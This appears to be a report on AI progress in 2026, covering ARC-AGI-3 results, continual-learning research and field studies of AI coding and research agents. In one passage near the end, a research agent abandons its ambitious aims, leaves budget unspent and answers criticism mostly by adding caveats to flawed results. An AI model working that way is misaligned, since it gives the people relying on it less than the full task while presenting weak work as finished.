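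The formula counts only moves, not thinking time or computing, so it measures fairly directly how much experience a player needs in a new game. The human baseline is harder to interpret. It leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, which makes it stricter than a true average. But the foundation paid people for finishing, not for using few moves, and pressing a key takes almost no effort. Many people probably tried things out when they could have stopped to think, which would make the baseline easier to beat.

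### From below 1% to 100%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for later models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
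| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All these scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps off the internet. The ranking depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and behind it in the other.

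According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It was run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, the setup OpenAI prefers. ARC Prize had expected move counts to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledges that they did not. Leading models tend to fail completely until they understand how a game works, and then play about as efficiently as people.

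In the Standard harness, Astra kept track of each game in a shorthand it invented while playing. In one game, where the player changes the length of colored parts, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", using numbers for the colors. Other models have done something similar, but the foundation found Astra's notes unusually precise.

### What the model may remember between moves

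The two columns differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. A reasoning model produces private reasoning before it replies. In the foundation's original setup, the harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only the reply, which contained the move and any notes the model chose to write. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

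OpenAI objected in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out the game afresh at every move because it could see what it had done but not why. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and the software replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

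The foundation at first refused to use any special harness for its official results, because a high score can reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software. In an early experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its developers had seen only three of the games, and their methods suited some games but not others.

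OpenAI's settings differ in that the company uses them in its ordinary products and did not design them for these games. The foundation accepted them in September as the Provider Adapter and now reports results with both the adapter and the Standard harness. It argues that the Standard harness lets people compare companies' models under identical conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes. It considers the adapter a separate test of how well a model does with the memory its maker built for it.

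Reporting both is sensible, but the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because human players didn't forget their thoughts after every move. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can write down what it will need after forgetting everything else. That skill is useful in a long project, but the human testers never had to show it. The adapter's drawback is that the foundation can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check what a model is relying on.

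It is also unclear which of OpenAI's two settings matters more. The adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% when Astra's reasoning effort was set to "none". A model at that setting should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may come from better handling of the record.

An outside harness went further than OpenAI's. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use the program to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this harness, while the same model scored 13.3% in the official setup. The higher figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because they reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. They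 could also study the public games in advance, and the foundation doesn't accept scores on them as evidence of progress.

Even so, a model that performed very poorly in July could evidently learn many of the games if it had a reliable way to record and test its ideas. The models have also improved. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on harder games less than two months later.

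### Competition entries that keep notes

Entries in the foundation's yearly competition must run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Winners must publish their code. In a preview contest in 2025, the best program scored 12.58%. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and otherwise relied heavily on trial and error.

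The top entries of 2026 test their guesses and keep notes on the results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which an open language model guesses a game's rules and tests the guess with a short series of moves. It then saves to files the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and small programs it can reuse. The files remain when the model's context fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours.

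Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so everything the system learned about a game went into its context and files. However, one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights that had been improved beforehand by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behavior.

"The Duck", an entry from the company Tufa Labs, treats each game as a programming problem. The model writes and runs short programs to examine the board, and the harness drops the oldest messages so that play can continue indefinitely. ARC Prize reports that the model did better when it improvised than when it used tools the team had made by hand. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that such systems' results come mostly from human work.

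The foundation announced the final results on December 4. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark the foundation had set for its grand prize. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. First prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose system keeps a complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code.

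These results support the conclusion that a model with fixed weights can teach itself the rules of an unfamiliar game within hours, on modest hardware, if it can write things down and consult them. Designers still contributed a lot, because they knew the format and could study 25 public games.

### Practice, cost and closed worlds

Developers could have trained their models on thousands of invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation tried to limit the benefit by making the secret games work very differently from the public ones. But it can't inspect developers' training data, and the format has been public since the preview in July 2025. The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% within six months of release is what heavy practice would produce.

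Better models and harnesses could also have produced the improvement. The gains from OpenAI's two settings can't be due to practice, since the weights stayed the same. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ends. Players can read that game's rules, though, so it tests something rather different. Without the training records, nobody outside the companies can say how much practice contributed.

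Chollet's formula for skill-acquisition efficiency divides by both built-in knowledge and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a player makes during the test. If Astra had practiced on ten thousand similar games beforehand, the same score would mean much lower efficiency. The problem is milder in the human results, where people who grew up with video games have a head start. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how fast a system learns a new game given everything it learned before. That is what matters to many users, but it doesn't fully separate learning from prior knowledge.

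Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per attempt. If they finished 42% of their attempts, as on the public games, each finished game cost about $35 including the bonus, or about a tenth of what Astra's cost. Most of that fee paid for people's time. The foundation calculates that electricity equal to the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. In the Standard harness, Astra's cost fell from $49,791 with no reasoning effort to $26,098 at maximum effort, even though its score rose.

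The main reason for caution about these results is the nature of the games. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. Every game has a definite way to win, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) explains that the same moves always produce the same result. A player can therefore trust a single clear observation, whereas someone learning to deal with suppliers can't, because the same email may get a refund from one and an angry phone call from another. The games also don't cover language, social situations or manual skill, so they are much better evidence about self-teaching than about breadth.

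The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The foundation also says it is looking for ways to evaluate AI systems that improve themselves.

Scoring such a test will be difficult, since few fields besides mathematics let a program check the quality of an idea. The earlier versions also followed the principle that tasks should be easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks. Most ordinary people don't find it easy to invent something new, so the foundation will have to choose fairly modest inventions or compare AI with a more unusual group of people.

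## Experiments on lasting learning and self-generated training

The models that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games kept what they learned about a game in their context or in files, and they needed it only until the game ended. An assistant in a job has to retain what it learns for months. The obvious method is to keep training the network after its release, but training on new material tends to degrade what a network learned earlier.

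### How a second task erases the first

A network with only two weights can show the problem. It multiplies its first input by weight $a$ and its second by weight $b$, and adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Training has set $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, which gives that answer. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. The second weight has no effect on task B, so training changes only $a$, from 1 to 3. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A is 4 instead of 2.

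With $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, it would get both tasks right. Training on task B alone never reaches those weights, because only task A gives a reason to change $b$. This sudden loss of old abilities during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. It also happens in large networks, because each weight contributes to many abilities.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network can forget an old task when it is trained on a new one. They taught a small network to add 1 to single digits, then to add 2. After one round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. This forgetting is just as easy to produce in a small modern language model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 2 million weights to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse their digits, then to sort them,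 and finally to add while keeping only the last three digits. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also become bad at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. They used 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training photographs 250 times and then had to sort 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder and the score counted only the current pair, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

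The network was up to 88% accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can draw only very simple distinctions. Accuracy declined in this way across many network designs and settings.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added categories five at a time until there were 100, and kept training on the old ones so that forgetting wouldn't confuse the results. At first the earlier training helped the network beat one trained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The decline was worst in a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk by reinforcement learning. Even on a floor that never changed, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed at every attempt.

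Inside these networks, many units (the simple elements that the weights connect) had gone silent or become near-copies of each other. Random starting weights give the units variety, and long training gradually uses it up. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, puts some back. Ordinary backpropagation works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. The continual version does this too, but also keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, $u$:

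$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01 \times |h| \times \sum |w|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w$ are its outgoing weights, so a unit that is silent or weakly connected gets a low score. From time to time, the algorithm takes the least useful unit that isn't brand new, gives it random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the 100-category experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

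Dohare and colleagues' conclusion that standard deep learning "does not work" where learning has to continue seems too broad. Penalizing large weights, a common technique, also kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, although the 100-category network used the same penalty and still lost plasticity. The researchers also say that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. An assistant that trained once a night would need more than five years to reach its 2,000th lesson. They did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost far too much, so these results don't show how soon such an assistant would lose plasticity.

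### Replaying old material

If the two-weight network alternates between training on tasks A and B, it does reach $a = 3$ and $b = -1$. Replay applies this idea to real networks by mixing old examples with the new ones. This is difficult when the old data is enormous, secret or no longer available.

Marek and colleagues got around this by having the model generate its own. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had the copy produce examples of the earlier tasks, which they mixed into the new training. In their four-task experiment, this eliminated forgetting. In larger experiments they trained the model to minimize

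$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new material, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is typically how far the model's predictions on old text have drifted from the frozen copy's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the drift counts. They used this to teach Verilog, a language for designing circuits, to a small Llama chat model. To get the old text, they gave the model nothing but the marker that begins a document, and it produced things like the opening of a medical paper and an essay on Cinderella. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

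Replay can't help a network that has no capacity left. Suppose the two-weight network gets a third task, in which the inputs are 0 and 1 and the right answer is 5. That requires $b = 5$, and no pair of weights satisfies all three tasks. Marek and colleagues found the same limit in a model with 6 million weights that had trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without that loss. Developers often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run, but models trained this way are probably the worst candidates for later learning.

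Replaying old training data can also help a model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay helped as much as having 1.87 times the new data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Developers already use replay to build models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing an open model's original training data with text the model generated itself, to preserve skills such as chat and reasoning.

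### Changing only some of the weights

Replay becomes more expensive as a model gains experience, because there is more to rehearse. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to avoid rehearsal by confining each lesson to weights that little else depends on. Their model has a memory of a million slots and uses only a few of them for any piece of text. When a new fact arrives, the method gives each slot the score

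$$\text{share of the new text's memory use} \times \log\frac{1001}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is how many of 1,000 samples of ordinary text also use the slot. If all of them do, the logarithm is zero and the slot stays as it is, however much the new fact relies on it. Such a slot probably does something general, such as grammar. The method then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, and by only 11% when they trained the selected memory slots. LoRA also trains few weights, so that alone is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. Forgetting seems to depend on whether other abilities rely on the weights that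 change.

Most models have no such memory, which is one practical obstacle. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added one to an existing small model and report that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Skills may be harder to learn this way than facts, because a skill such as negotiating with suppliers could depend on too many weights for any small set to hold it.

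### Models that write their own lessons

Raw text is surprisingly poor training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on a short passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Training raised its score only from 32.7% to 33.5%. In their system, SEAL, the model first writes its own study notes, mostly statements that follow from the passage.

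The model learns to write good notes by trial and error. It writes several sets of notes on a passage, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each set and gives every copy the same questions. Further training then makes the model more likely to write notes like those used to train the copy that answered best.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
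| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After practice, the model's own notes were about as useful to it as notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It still got more than half the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues had chosen passages it could understand well when it saw them. They also report that a smaller model, with about 1 billion weights, had 72.5% success on ARC puzzles, but on only eight puzzles, chosen because it could solve them with the right training.

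SEAL is called "self-adapting," but people supplied the questions and correct answers for its practice. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, explains that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, but that in both projects it chooses only the training data and some settings for a fixed procedure. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages, without any measure to prevent forgetting, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined.

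In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) got better retention by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has a worked example in its context and the student doesn't. The student attempts the task, and training moves its probabilities for each word toward the teacher's. This turns in-context learning into a lasting change in the weights. The training disturbs less of what the model already knows because the student is trained on its own answers, and the teacher's are never very different from them.

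With this method, one model learned in sequence to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, and it kept each skill as it learned the next. Ordinary training on the same examples made it lose each skill once training on the next began. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary training. With a smaller model, it did worse than ordinary training because the model was too weak at in-context learning to be a useful teacher. The method also did not prevent all loss of older abilities.

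### Notes instead of new weights

A system can avoid all this damage by leaving its weights unchanged and keeping what it learns in files. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches on articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's original training. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
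|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Training with the model as its own teacher | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Looking things up worked better than every kind of training, though the best kind came close. The comparison favored lookup because the software always supplied the right article. A real assistant has to find the article itself, and may fail to detect that a search is needed.

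Models can also use files and long contexts to carry skill from one attempt to the next. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that the research group Epoch AI had models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Outsiders can't retrain these models between games, so the improvement presumably came from what the models could read about their earlier attempts. Earlier models gained much less from practice, so using experience well seems to depend partly on the model's ability and not just on having somewhere to write.

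### Learning without human examples

The methods above still depend on people for texts, questions or worked examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network began with random weights, and it learned by playing against itself. Before each move, a search looked several moves ahead, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's final result. Because looking ahead usually finds a slightly better move than a first guess, the network could keep improving by learning from the search. AlphaZero became stronger than the best existing programs.

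Language models can also train on problems they set themselves. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 project by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model must then predict the output without running the program, or work backward from the output to an input. It is rewarded for setting problems that it solves only some of the time, since it learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

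In both cases an outside check determines what is right, either the rules of the game or the computer that runs the program. Without such a check, a model has to judge its own work. One method is to ask it the same question many times and train it on the most common answer as if it were correct. If a question has two plausible answers, this training pushes a model that is right 60% of the time toward 100%, and one that is right 40% of the time toward zero. The model becomes more consistent either way, but it can't correct a mistake that it usually makes. Zweiger and colleagues likewise argue that a model's current ability to evaluate answers limits such methods.

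This is a large part of why self-generated training suits mathematics and programming so well. In office work, an accounting system provides the same kind of check when it rejects a badly entered refund. An apology to an angry supplier is much harder to learn from, because the reply may come weeks later and depend on things unrelated to the apology.

### Whether the weights have to change

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked on the plasticity experiments with Dohare, thinks that a system without continual learning is missing a central part of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents their main argument, the "big world hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, the world is vastly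 more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent's beliefs are approximations that it has to keep revising. This goes further than the argument that nobody can list all tasks in advance, because even a familiar task changes when suppliers hire new staff or a government changes its tax rules.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that agents would reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this to Sutton's 2019 essay, which argued that methods relying on computing power and little built-in knowledge eventually beat those that rely on human insight. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton rejected the idea that a language model is a good starting point for learning from experience, arguing that nothing in its framework defines what makes an action good.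 His view is hard to reconcile with the success of reasoning models, which start as language models and then improve through reinforcement learning.

Sutton also told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but the 2024 experiments don't show it, because they measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how much they remembered of old ones.

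Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for existing methods in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that broad training already gives models far more knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning does much of what people do when they learn on the job, though it is a little weaker and doesn't last as long. He said that reading a million tokens could amount to "days of human learning", and that making contexts longer was an engineering problem. He thought broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure.

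Amodei's best example was programming, where a new employee may need six months to understand a large program but a model can read it into its context and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, which no file contains. Amodei answered that an AI could study past edits, read viewers' comments and ask questions. That would recover some of what the editors know, but Patel's point still holds for anything people can recognize without being able to explain it.

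A long job can also outgrow the context window. If the job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text per working day, a million-token context fills up in about 33 working days, and six months of work would need nearly 4 million tokens. The assistant could summarize the text, but it would have to guess which details will matter later.

The big world hypothesis implies that something in the system has to keep changing, but an assistant can meet that requirement as well by revising its notes every day as by revising its weights, so the hypothesis doesn't settle the matter in Sutton's favor.

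Frequent retraining is another way to keep up. As Dohare and colleagues describe, developers usually handle a lot of new data by discarding the old network and training a new one on everything. This avoids forgetting, because the old data is still included, and loss of plasticity, because the weights start fresh. Retraining is expensive, but leading companies now seem to do it often. In December 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its models, including three unreleased ones dated August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, adds that the November model is clearly better than Claude Fable 5.2. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, which is less than people tend to assume.

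Releasing a new model every month or two can keep general knowledge fairly current. But the model won't know one firm's department codes unless the firm's records go into the training data, which many firms would refuse to allow, and training a separate model from scratch for every customer would be far too expensive. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was also working on a single model that learns on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells models with fixed weights and Oak Lab's plans depend on such models being inadequate.

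No experiment has run long enough to decide between them. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills, Lin and colleagues taught a thousand facts, and Epoch AI's models played ten games. In the training experiments, researchers chose the lessons, made sure they were correct and knew which old abilities to check afterward. There is good evidence that a network can learn new things and keep most of the old ones under those conditions. When a network is used at work, nobody announces when one task ends and another begins, some of the lessons are wrong, and the loss of a rarely used skill may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

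Patel's standard would be a fair test. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI editor after six months of working with each. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that this would take one to three years.

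## What systems in use show about uneven ability and learning on the job

People have now used AI at work for long enough to check part of Patel's argument, although nobody appears to have run the six-month comparison he proposed. If gaps in breadth or learning matter as much as supporters of the two-part goal believe, AI should help less with real jobs than people would expect from its test scores.

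### Patel's argument and the replies

Patel (2025) disputed the view that existing models would transform the economy even if AI progress stopped. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. He thought large companies had not reorganized around language models because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of them, not because the companies' managers were old-fashioned. An AI assistant can't replace an employee if it doesn't improve with months of feedback as the employee does.

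By late 2025, AI companies were paying suppliers to build environments where models practice using a web browser or Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes him arguing that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

But a developer can train a model on Excel once and sell that skill to everyone, so training on widely used software makes sense even if models never learn on the job. Patel's argument is strongest for knowledge specific to one workplace, such as his taste in video clips, because this training can't cover it.

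Amodei replied that broad training and long contexts may be enough. Others blamed the user. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, called the problem a "Skill Issue" and thought a hundred hours of tinkering was too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he figures out how to make AI do something, it's done. But then Mowshowitz has done the learning himself, which takes time that a good employee would save him.

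Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning did for years after it first appeared in GPT-3, and thinks it may take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level.

### More code but few extra releases

Programming offers the best field evidence, because software records each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because one from the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

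The three generations of tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and hand back a proposal. They raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 36%, 109% and 34% of the earlier level, respectively, which add up to the study's headline figure of about 180%. Releases, the versions that developers package for users, rose by a total of only 30%.

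Part of that contrast comes from how Demirer and colleagues built the totals. Autonomous agents couldn't publish releases, so they add to the first total but not the second. Without them, the gap is still large, at about 145% against 30%. The figures also average each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers have a lot of influence. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

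People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues studied two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the effect of interactive agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to check, combine and choose among the results of the stage before, and AI has not made them equally fast at all of this. If one stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, their fitted model implies that the next stage's output grows by

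$$g = \left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so $A$ is 3.28 and $g$ is about 1.54, a 54% increase in files changed. Using 1.54 as the next $A$ gives the increase in commits, and the same step is repeated up to releases.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, by the formula | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
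| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Proposals to merge changes | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The fit is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose two constants to match only five figures, and they call the exercise suggestive. The last column is more informative. Even with unlimited code, the formula allows only 59% more files, but interactive agents produced 187% more. The agents must also have helped directly with later stages, so the bottleneck is moving toward publication as the tools improve.

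The formula doesn't explain why a person is needed at each stage. The agent may make mistakes it can't detect, which would be a gap in its abilities. Or the firm may require a named employee to approve every change, or release code only once a month however much is ready, and these limits would remain even if the agent were perfect.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. This suggests that AI can handle at least some of the later stages. The agent needed help once, when it forgot where some login details were stored. This memory failure fits Patel's argument, but a better filing system could have prevented it.

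Demirer and colleagues also found that about 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's store in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor or customers have too little time to find the good ones, but the data can't show which. Missing abilities in the models and limits outside them probably both hold back finished software, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributes.

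### Separating the model from its users

Field data can cover many months of ordinary work, so it can show whether an assistant becomes more useful over time. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits declined and then leveled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the latest models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Among early autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the period, the effect did not grow after its initial jump.

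This supports Patel's observation that months of use do not make an assistant better. It also supports the reply to him, because the improvement came from a new model instead. But commits measure only the amount of work, and an assistant could learn a developer's preferences without producing more commits.

In the same data, Claude Code raised its users' own commits by 199%, OpenAI's Codex by 94% and GitHub's interactive agent by 43%. The data don't show whether Claude Code is the better product or attracts more skilled programmers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The benefit apparently goes to senior developers, which suggests that experience matters.

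Randomized experiments could settle more, but they are becoming hard to run. In METR's first experiment, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down (by 19%, according to Demirer and colleagues). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up, but that some people declined to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to help with them. The experiment therefore probably understates the gain. Other measures can overstate it because, as METR (2026) points out, people use AI for extra tasks it does quickly, including some that weren't worth doing before, so a gain in speed can exceed the gain in value.

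### Open-ended research

Patel attributes the slow spread of AI to what models lack. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of change. For example, even if AI finds drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years unless institutions find better ways to test those drugs.

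They also see a "growing chasm" between the models' performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind this claim, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. The researchers gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Claude Opus 4.8, and computers for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

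The agent did all the engineering without human help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time left and more than half the credit unspent. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing results. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

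The agent had the criticism available but did not change course, so a better memory alone would probably not have prevented these failures. Patel's employee has to remember feedback and also recognize when it calls for starting over.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Newer models have since replaced both systems. The experiment is good evidence that a gap existed in mid-2026, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Earlier results also suggest a gap. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks under short time limits but lost to them under long ones.

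Some evidence suggests that models' judgment is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing one step is easier than deciding to abandon a project, and the human's choice was not necessarily right.

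### AI research inside Anthropic

If AI can take over AI research, developers could use it to fill the remaining gaps in breadth and learning. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track this. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

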